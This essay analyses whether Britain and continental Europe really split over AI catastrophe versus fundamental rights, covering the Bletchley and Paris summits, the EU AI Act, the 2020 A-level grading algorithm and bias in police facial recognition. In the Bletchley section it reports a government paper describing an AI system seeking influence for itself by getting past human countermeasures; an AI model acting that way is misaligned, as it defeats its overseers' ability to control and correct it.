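# Is the split between Britain and continental Europe over AI risk overstated?

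## The claim that Britain fears catastrophe and the continent defends rights

Governments in Britain and continental Europe began to write policies on artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of the 2010s. At first they shared many concerns, including economic growth, public trust, biased software and the use of personal data. Since 2023, commentators have often contrasted a British fear of catastrophe with a continental concern for people's rights. In this account, British ministers worry about dangers such as an AI system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon or one that nobody can switch off, while politicians and officials on the continent worry about harms such as an algorithm wrongly marking a benefit claimant as a fraudster or a hiring program rejecting an applicant because of her sex.

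Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, up to human extinction. People might misuse AI, for instance for biological warfare or hacking, or lose control of it, becoming unable to direct, correct or stop it. These fears mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the European Union (EU), fundamental rights are those in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and fair process; in Britain, the term refers mainly to rights in the Human Rights Act. The usual account is about framing, meaning whether a speaker or document puts catastrophic risk or threats to fundamental rights first.

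Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, with the developers' consent. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models under the 2024 EU AI Act. The Act applies in every member state, and most of its duties apply to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring. It also has a tier for the "systemic risk" of the most advanced general-purpose models.

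"The continent" covers the EU's institutions, the mainland European states and the Nordic countries, including Norway, which is outside the EU. Ireland applies the AI Act as an EU member but is not on the mainland, so Irish evidence is relevant to EU law but not to continental opinion.

### Who describes the split

Much of the writing on the split dates from the weeks around November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Shortly before the summit, Clara Riedl-Riedenstein and Bill Echikson wrote for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had seen a gap and meant to fill it. The EU, the G7 and the OECD were working on most aspects of AI regulation but had largely avoided discussing an "existential threat". A week after the summit, Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected in *AI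 Safety Summit* that Britain need not have thrown "its full weight behind the Frontier Risks narrative". He cited the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, as a law that takes account of immediate harms and human rights. In 2025 Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation contrasted Britain's "safety" summit with that year's "action" summit in Paris, and described panic about existential risk as a distraction from biased algorithms and data privacy.

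None of these writers goes quite as far as the popular version of the claim. Riedl-Riedenstein and Echikson wrote only that most other forums had avoided most such talk, and Marsh accepted that governments should listen to national-security worries, even speculative ones.

An older contrast, over how strictly to regulate AI, is easy to confuse with this one. In May 2023, half a year before Bletchley, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) described Britain as leaving AI to its existing regulators with a light touch while the EU wrote binding law. Writers who have strictness in mind tend to associate the word "safety" with the EU. *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*, in the London business newspaper City AM, calls the EU's framework "safety-first". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung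 and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, places Britain between "a US-style focus on growth and an EU-style focus on safety". Britain is therefore the more safety-minded side if safety means protection from catastrophe, but not if it means strict rules.

The usual contrast between Britain and the continent also resembles a dispute among AI researchers that had little to do with countries. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Other researchers replied that the letter overlooked harms that AI companies were already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the resulting picture of two camps a caricature. They find that the two sides do differ over how likely AI is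 to escape control. But people on both sides want regulation, distrust the companies' promises and support many of the same proposals. Anyone who assigns one camp to London and the other to Brussels repeats that caricature and also treats it as a geographical divide.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The *strong claim* is that Britain cares about catastrophe and not rights, and the continent about rights and not catastrophe. It makes four unqualified assertions, so one solid counterexample would refute it. Small counterexamples are easy to find. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in 2023. Britain was a founding member in 2020 of the Global Partnership on AI, which promotes AI consistent with human rights,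 according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). But a speech and a membership are weak evidence of care. A legal duty, an enforcement case or a staffed team would be much stronger evidence.

The *moderate claim* is that both sides care about both dangers but each puts a different one first. Isolated counterexamples are weak evidence against it, because it allows for them. It would be refuted if equivalent sources on each side, such as summit declarations or regulators, had the same order of priorities. It would also fail if the order depended more on the party in power, or on the year, than on the country.

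The *claim about means* is that Britain and the EU differ less in what they fear than in how they respond, with Britain relying on voluntary testing and the EU on binding law. Three things would count against it: a British statute imposing duties on frontier developers, an EU failure to enforce its own duties, or proof that the two sides' fears are far apart. The claim has held so far for Britain. Ritchie and colleagues record that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier development but had not done so when they wrote. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, later told a parliamentary committee that she would not bring in a "big all-encompassing bill".

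### Why speeches, laws and budgets can disagree

Speeches are the easiest evidence to collect and take the least effort to produce. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy followed immediately. Two years later, his government's National AI Strategy still had a regulatory focus on bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs, with a section on catastrophic risk near the end. Someone who read only the speeches would date Britain's shift towards concern about catastrophe to 2019, about four years before it founded an institute to test for catastrophic risks.

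Laws take more political effort, so they are better evidence of what a government will act on, but their wording can still mislead. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that rights in the AI Act and in the EU's data-protection law work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests, whatever the rhetoric around them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives some support to this argument. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It therefore aims for a sufficiently low risk to rights, weighed against the system's purpose, although it treats some impacts as unacceptable however improbable they are. A law that treats rights this way already shares some of the language British officials use to discuss catastrophe.

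British data-protection and equality law applies to AI without mentioning it, so a count of AI statutes would understate what Britain does about rights. But *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, finds that many British regulators lack the resources, powers and expertise to deal properly with algorithmic bias and privacy. If that is right, the count would not understate Britain's efforts by much.

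A duty in EU law may not take effect for years. *How the EU and UK diverge in regulating AI* (Solicitors Journal) explains that the AI Act's high-risk category covers systems that decide on state benefits, creditworthiness and recruitment. This makes it the part of the Act most concerned with rights in daily life. The EU has postponed the duties for this category to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

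Funding and staffing indicate a government's priorities. The Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* called AISI, under its earlier name, the best-funded body in the international network of such institutes. This suggests that Britain focuses on catastrophe, but AISI's budget doesn't show how much the country's data-protection and equality regulators spend on AI. A fair comparison would set total British spending in these areas against total continental spending, including that of national authorities.

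### What content analysis can and cannot settle

The direct way to test the moderate claim would be to code British and continental texts of the same kind and years by one method, then count how often each group puts catastrophe or rights first. No such study seems to exist, though several come close.

The largest study is about jobs. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Britain and 18 continental states. They used keyword lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model then identified 5,317 that dealt with AI and work, and recorded whether each presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. The model did not see the speaker's party. It agreed with the lead human coder on whether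 a speech was relevant in 97.8 per cent of 538 test speeches.

Continental countries differ from one another. Spain, Belgium and Italy are among the countries where speakers lean towards describing AI as a threat to work, while German speakers lean strongly towards describing it as an opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg do not single out Britain at either extreme. Views also differ greatly by party. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis describe AI as a threat to work, whereas opportunity appears in 80 to 86 per cent of conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right speeches. Most of the threat talk is about lost jobs and income, so these findings do not compare fear of catastrophe with concern for rights. Chueri and Törnberg also warn against reading much into national rankings and note that speech does not directly measure enacted policy. Still, if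 continental countries and parties disagree this much about AI and work, they may also disagree on other subjects.

A suitable method exists for comparing press coverage, but nobody has applied it to the continent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gathered 31,252 articles from 115 news sites between January 2022 and October 2024 and sorted the harms in them by a standard list of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The list has separate headings for discrimination, privacy, misuse and the failure of AI systems, which is close to what a test of the split requires. The study covered the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, because the researchers wanted articles in English. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category across the sample, and its share was markedly larger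 in British outlets than in Indian or Israeli ones. That is some evidence against the idea that the British press is preoccupied with catastrophe.

Studies that do compare British and continental newspapers address other questions. Duberry and Hamidi (2021), in *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, hand-coded 35 articles from papers that included the *Guardian*, *Le Monde* and the Swiss *Le Temps*. They contrasted optimistic American coverage with more balanced European coverage, and grouped the *Guardian* with the European papers. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) lists a comparison of how newspapers in eight countries, including Britain, covered the digitisation of work.

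The research project with the most relevant choice of countries covered Britain, Germany, France and Canada. *Shaping 21st Century AI*, a summary of the project from the German research funder DFG, describes debates in media, policy and research from 2012 onwards. Economic stories dominated early on, and critics in policy and civil society then raised discrimination, inequality and corporate power. The summary presents these as trends across the four countries and mentions no divide between catastrophe and rights. But most of the period came before 2023, so a divide that opened at the Bletchley summit would hardly show.

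Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* measures how much weight the national AI strategies of 86 countries give to each of several frames. His preliminary finding is that most strategies combine frames. If that holds for the European strategies in the set, it fits the moderate claim better than the strong one.

Each of the remaining studies covers only one side, and their categories do not match. *A topic analysis of German media coverage of AI* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski) sorts 4,968 German articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* covers eight months of articles from six British outlets and finds most of them tied to industry concerns. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares the European and Swiss parliaments with the legislatures of the United States and Singapore, but does not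 include Britain.

Two of the studies that cover only one side give the usual account some support. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that short-term risks gained ground in Swedish public debate after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while the long-term perspective rarely appeared. But it compared Sweden with American developers and computer scientists, not with Britain. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from CAIS, a German centre for internet research, reports that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. British policy did change, which may be the main reason the contrast appeared when it did. Ritchie and colleagues recall that in July 2022 ministers were asking regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". About sixteen months later, Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley.

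### Whom the contrast has suited

The evidence is best for the British government. Its wish for a distinct role after Brexit is on record. In July 2021 Oliver Dowden, then a cabinet minister, wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". His subject was rules rather than dangers, and the link to catastrophe came in 2023, when Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the summit's subject on a podcast. According to Marsh, she argued that nobody had yet done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier".

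Britain's ambition to convene other countries on AI predates its focus on catastrophe. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that London hold a global summit on the *ethical* use of AI by the end of 2019. This does not mean the later fear was a pretext. Ritchie and colleagues trace British concern about catastrophe to around 2012 and the early successes of DeepMind, the London AI company. Under Keir Starmer, the useful contrast became how strictly AI is regulated. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, by Critch and Luke, quotes a passage from his government's January 2025 action plan about an advantage over "other more regulated jurisdictions".

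The case that EU officials want to keep the contrast sharp is mostly inference. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* points out that claiming a law is driven by rights gives it legitimacy and implies that other jurisdictions neglect rights. That is a plausible motive, but the paper compares the EU with the United States, and it does not show an official using Britain's fear of catastrophe to defend the AI Act. Von der Leyen's warning about extinction is also hard to reconcile with any plan to keep the contrast sharp.

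The contrast was evidently useful to campaigners. Marsh complained about attention and money. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for civil-society work on AI provided roughly €2 million a year. He could cite the AI Act to argue that a government could choose differently, though he said in the same article that the Act still had loopholes.

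Marsh also thought that catastrophe appeals to journalists, and Riedl-Riedenstein and Echikson mention headlines about "Godlike AI". The British press studies suggest that this interest had limits, since they also found coverage of industry news and socioeconomic harms. An interest in catastrophe also doesn't imply an interest in comparing countries. When a newspaper clearly gains from setting Britain against the EU, it compares how heavily they regulate. City AM, for example, warns that closer ties with the EU could strangle British AI firms.

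## The Bletchley and Paris summits, read from their own documents

Two summits did the most to establish the usual contrast between Britain and continental Europe. Sunak's government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. The summit documents give some support, though less than one might expect, to the view that Britain brought countries together to discuss catastrophe, France shifted the discussion to fairness and inclusion, and Britain would not go along.

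### What Britain put on the Bletchley agenda

In their introduction to the summit, British officials defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI to anyone from a single person to the whole world, including psychological and economic harms. A biased hiring program would fall within that definition. The agenda was much narrower, covering two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Officials mentioned misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation two paragraphs later, after saying that the government did not mean to minimise them. They thought existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best places to deal with those risks.

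A week before the summit the government also published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, with a disclaimer that it was not official policy. It puts the risks in a different order. The chapter on risks starts with conditions that could make several dangers worse, such as the lack of safety standards, then covers harms to society, misuse and loss of control, in that order. The part on society covers false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. *Frontier AI* explains that models absorb stereotypes from the text they train on, and that deleting race or gender from the data rarely helps because a model can infer both from names and places. Biased text written by AI may then end up in the training data of later models. The paper is most concerned about recruitment, lending and healthcare. The first two are also on the EU AI Act's high-risk list.

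The parts on misuse and loss of control are together much longer than the part on society, but their tone is cautious. On biological weapons, the paper notes that experts disagree about how large the danger is and that studies had not yet compared AI's help with that of an ordinary web search. It describes two ways of losing control. People might hand over one decision after another until taking them back became too difficult. Or a system might seek influence for itself, but only if it were both disposed to do so and able to get past human countermeasures. The paper calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It also suggests that discrimination by a model is a kind of alignment problem, since the system is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. On that view, a biased hiring program and an AI system that escapes control are partly the same engineering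 failure, which leaves less room for a country to prioritize one over the other.

### What the governments signed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day. Human rights appear in its opening paragraph. The second paragraph covers AI's use in housing, employment, education and justice, and the third lists issues governments need to address, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection. The signatories called all these issues "critically important". They turn to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph, where they discuss the risks of misuse and loss of control and the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

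The Bletchley Declaration, the best-known British document on AI catastrophe, mentions rights first but makes stronger commitments on frontier risks. The signatories "welcome" work on rights going on elsewhere and "affirm" that it is necessary, but they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. The work programme near the end has two items, both about frontier AI: building shared scientific evidence on the risks, and developing policies that include testing tools and more openness from developers. The Declaration has no similar programme for bias or privacy, only a general promise to address a broad range of risks through existing forums. The UK government's press release (2023) was narrower still, introducing the Declaration as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of *frontier* AI.

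From the continent, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the EU. Ireland and Türkiye signed too. No Nordic country did, but we can infer little about Nordic opinion from that, because Britain chose the guests and wanted only a few countries. The signatures matter more, because these governments accepted the word "catastrophic" while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

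Some of them went further the next day. According to the chair's statement on *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the EU joined Britain, the United States and others in recognising that governments and AI developers needed to work together. Mistral, the French AI company, was among the developers that took part. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) records that the governments promised to develop public testing of models, as their circumstances allowed, and the companies promised to support independent testing of their next models. The pledge was voluntary, and the condition about circumstances left governments a lot of room to do less. Still, three of the largest EU states and the EU itself made it, and the strong claim does not explain why.

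The closed-door discussions were more mixed than the agenda or the press release. The British government published notes from each table in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), again with a warning that they were not its policy. Participants at the table on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out in future. They raised the possibility of restricting, or even pausing, some frontier development. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired a table on AI's effects on society. Her group's notes applied the word "existential" to known risks as well, describing them as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

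The summary Britain wrote as chair describes misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but also reports that participants differed over which risks to put first. A later passage calls for addressing current harms with the same energy and urgency. In it, Britain and other countries welcome the treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the EU, was then negotiating.

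### The critics were often British

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak to complain about the summit. The signatories argued that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and had focused too much on remote "existential risks" from systems built by the companies that wanted to write the rules. Meanwhile, they said, people were losing jobs to algorithms, and lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*).

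Three British organisations coordinated the letter, although the usual account assigns its argument to the continent. They were the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* names many of the signatories, including the British civil-liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch and the unions Unite, Unison and Prospect. Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a former interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, signed as individuals. The European Trade Union Confederation also signed, as did American and global bodies.

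Other complaints came from both sides of the Channel. In *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Amnesty International warned against letting speculation about "existential threats" lead the summit. Amnesty also belonged to a coalition, under the European Digital Rights network, that was pressing the EU for a law to protect human rights. Months earlier, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised the term "frontier" models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, he thought the term kept changing which models were up for regulation, so that those already on the market escaped it.

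The best-known continental critic, Marsh of a German campaign group, disliked the British summit's publicity more than its main result, the testing agreement. He objected to the frontier narrative, but thought governments could use the agreement to enforce a European rights law, the AI Act, by checking the high-risk systems it covers. He worried that testers would look only for exotic dangers and ignore working conditions, environmental damage and the use of people's data.

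The government answered that other forums were already dealing with these harms. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that British officials pointed to the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak also argued from the severity of existential risk. He told people not to lose sleep over it "right now", but said the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about.

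This answer was reasonable for international policy, since those forums existed, Britain took part in them, and a two-day summit cannot cover everything. It was weaker for domestic policy, because the OECD could hardly correct decisions made by British public bodies. In the same speech, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, while Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group was complaining about biased automated decisions that these bodies were already making.

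### What Paris offered instead

At Bletchley, participants expected France to host a later "AI Safety Summit". The French government called its event the AI *Action* Summit and also changed the agenda and size. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* sets three aims: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. The programme began with AI in public services and the future of work. Britain had planned for about 100 participants. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, France brought in more than 1,000, from over 100 countries, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

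The Paris summit closed with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* summarises its aims as widening access to AI to narrow digital divides, and making AI transparent, safe, secure, trustworthy and sustainable. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas, an Oxford professor, welcomed the statement as a move away from Bletchley's rhetoric of existential threat and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from the Australian industry department, instead presents it as building on the Bletchley Declaration and the declaration agreed in Seoul in 2024.

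According to The Independent's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, 57 countries signed, including China and India, along with the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. A notice from the Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure* (2025), shows that every member state's delegation had voted by 6 February for the EU to endorse the text. The vote is a better guide to the range of continental support than the Bletchley list because it included Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which had no seats at Bletchley, although the text was general enough to be easy to vote for.

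Fundamental rights were among the themes of the Paris summit, by Tasioulas's account, but they were not the main one. The statement's title refers to inclusion and sustainability, and the politicians talked a good deal about growth. The BBC reports that von der Leyen praised the summit's focus on action and promised innovation and open-source technology. Macron defended the need for rules, but the German broadcaster DW reports that he also called for less red tape.

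### Why Britain refused to sign

Britain said it did not sign the Paris statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. In July 2025 Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated these reasons in a letter to a fellow peer, adding that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

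The complaint about governance is hard to take at face value, because the Bletchley Declaration, which a British government had been proud of, also left each country to regulate according to its own circumstances. The complaint about security is more plausible. The Bletchley signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, whereas press accounts of the Paris text mention safety and security mainly as general qualities AI should have. Even so, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

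The main rival explanation is that Britain was following the United States, which also refused to sign. Before the text came out, The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that Britain would not sign after American objections to words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". Britain also had a motive, because President Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. Tasioulas attributes the refusal partly to strategic alignment with Washington. Mando Rachovitsa, a human-rights lawyer writing for Opinio Juris, goes further, treating it as the moment Britain's turn away from AI safety became visible, followed by AISI's change of name.

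Downing Street denied that it was following the United States when it declined to sign the Paris communique. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, and a minister, Alex Norris, repeated the denial on television. The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing. JD Vance, the American vice-president, wanted growth put ahead of safety and warned that regulation could kill the industry, while Britain wanted the communique to say more about security. This difference supports the denial less than it seems to, because a government that had built its reputation on AI safety would have had trouble using Vance's argument even if it was following his lead.

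A third possibility is that Britain disliked the environmental commitments. UKAI, a British trade body for AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because the industry needs more energy and partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. But ministers did not mention energy, and Britain signed the separate sustainability agreement, so the environmental commitments were probably not the obstacle.

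The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, offers a partial test of why Britain stayed out in Paris. Its declaration had much in common with the Paris statement. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists its themes, among them skills, wider access, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI, and economic growth. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) confirms that both the United States and Britain signed this time. If thin treatment of national security was enough to keep Britain out in Paris, it is odd that Britain accepted a declaration built on these themes a year later. Alignment with Washington accounts for both decisions, since the two countries signed together at Bletchley and New Delhi and stayed out together in Paris.

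That pattern would also appear if the two governments had reached the same judgement independently each time, and no published document shows Britain following Washington's decision. A summit where only one of them signed would be more informative. On this evidence, alignment with Washington probably played a part, and the official reasons alone do not explain the refusal well.

### How far the pair supports the moderate claim

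If Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement because the text was too thin on security, the refusal is good evidence that it ranks dangers differently from France, but if it refused in order to please Washington, the refusal is mostly evidence about trade and diplomacy. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government was risking its standing as a leader in safe and ethical AI. It did not see the refusal as a stand for safety.

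The hosts' choices are firmer evidence than the refusal, because each government was free to set the title, guest list and agenda. Britain put catastrophic risks from misuse and loss of control first. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration and could have kept that focus, but it chose access, the environment and work. This favours the moderate claim, though more clearly for Britain than for the continent, because the summits do not show France putting fundamental rights first and one host cannot speak for the whole continent.

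The fifteen months between the summits also make them harder to compare. Britain changed its governing party in that time and the United States changed its president, so some of the difference between Bletchley and Paris may be due to timing. Every EU government endorsed the Paris statement, but this does not settle the question, because most of them had never been asked to sign the Bletchley declaration.

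The two sides were closer on how to manage AI risk than their later reputations suggest. France, Germany, Italy and the EU backed the voluntary testing plan, and several participants at Bletchley said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Britain's official position was still the same in July 2025, when Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

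## British action on biased algorithms and human rights

The summits show what British ministers wanted to discuss with other governments. Their record at home fits the strong claim less well, because Britain had a national scandal over an unfair algorithm three years before Bletchley. Since then British governments have reviewed algorithmic bias, tested police software for it and signed a treaty on AI and human rights, but they have been much slower to legislate.

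### The exam grades of 2020

In spring 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent the exam boards the grade teachers expected each student to get in each subject and the student's rank in the class. Teachers had no chance to agree on a common standard beforehand, and some schools were likely to be more generous than others, as *How Ofqual Standardises Grades* explains. Ofqual, the exams regulator, therefore designed a model to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

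Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a diagram from one of the exam boards, sets out the steps. The model started from the school's results in that subject between 2017 and 2019. It raised or lowered them if the 2020 class had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous classes had. This fixed how many of each grade the school would get, and the exam board then gave the grades out in rank order. In Ofqual's formula, the school's share of a given grade was

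C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of past students at the school who got that grade. q is the share predicted for this year's class from its earlier exam results, based on the national pattern, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous classes. r is the fraction of students whose earlier results Ofqual could trace. The formula does not include the teachers' grades.

Suppose a school has 20 history students. Over the previous three years, 10 per cent of its history students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. Nobody got an A*, the top grade. This year's class did slightly better in earlier exams, which nationally would mean five percentage points more As and five fewer Cs. If Ofqual can trace everyone's results, r is 1 and the school gets three As, six Bs, seven Cs and four Ds. Its teachers had proposed one A*, four As, seven Bs, six Cs and two Ds.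 Going down the ranking, eight of the 20 students end up a grade below their teachers' estimate. The best student drops from an A* to an A, and nothing she did that year could have prevented it, because the model gave her school no A* to award. (The real model had a further national adjustment, which the example leaves out.)

In England, about 39 per cent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Ofqual had foreseen the problem faced by the best student in the example. Its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* identifies extremely able students at schools with more average intakes as the group of particular interest.

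Students in small classes did better. A handful of past results is a poor guide, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades for these classes. FFT Education Datalab concluded in *A level results 2020* (2020) that this was why results rose more in subjects with few entrants, such as music and modern languages. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they benefited more.

According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was similar across social groups overall. Better-off students lost more at A and A*, while poorer students lost more at lower grades, so the many people who remember the algorithm as marking down the poor are only partly right. The basic unfairness was that students lost grades because of how other people at their school had done.

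The regulator gave way on 17 August, four days after the results came out, and let students keep the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* later explained that the calculated grades "did not command public confidence". No court had ordered the change. The episode shows that a British government could not ignore an unfair algorithm once its victims were numerous and visible. The reversal was also quick compared with the Dutch benefits scandal, which went on for years. The episode is weaker evidence of how Britain treats people who never learn that an algorithm has marked them down.

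### A court ruling, a review and a list of principles

In the same week, on 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. One ground was that the force had breached equality law by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Binding action on this point came in Britain before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

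In November 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions that it had begun before the exam scandal. The review covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, which overlap heavily with the uses the AI Act later classed as high-risk. The reviewers wanted public bodies to be required to disclose how they use algorithms in significant decisions about individuals.

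The government responded with a public register. Since 2021 officials have had a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for telling the public what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The form was voluntary until 2024, when ministers required central government departments to use it. That requirement is government policy, though, and a sceptic would want a statutory duty.

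Fairness was also one of five principles in the government's AI white paper of March 2023, alongside safety, transparency, accountability and the ability to challenge a decision. Under the fairness principle, AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights or discriminate unfairly against them. The white paper left existing regulators to apply the principles without new powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI, but none is dedicated to it. Regulators told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not be enough and that they also needed more money and closer cooperation.

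### Measuring bias in police facial recognition

The best numbers on bias in a British public service come from police software. Forces use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare a still picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, with stored photographs. Retrospective searches can use the Police National Database, which has about 19 million searchable photographs of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 facial searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

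In August 2021, London's Metropolitan Police received Home Office money to test the accuracy and fairness of its own software, made by NEC. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, ran the tests. The trade publication ID Tech Wire reports that the differences between groups were not statistically significant at the default setting.

The software on the national database, made by Cognitec, did much worse. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in about half the searches, so any match in the rest was wrong.

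The software gives every comparison a similarity score, and the police set a threshold above which it returns a match. Raising the threshold returns fewer people who have nothing to do with the case but misses more of the people the police are looking for. The table shows how often a search found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned someone else when the person was not.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
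|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
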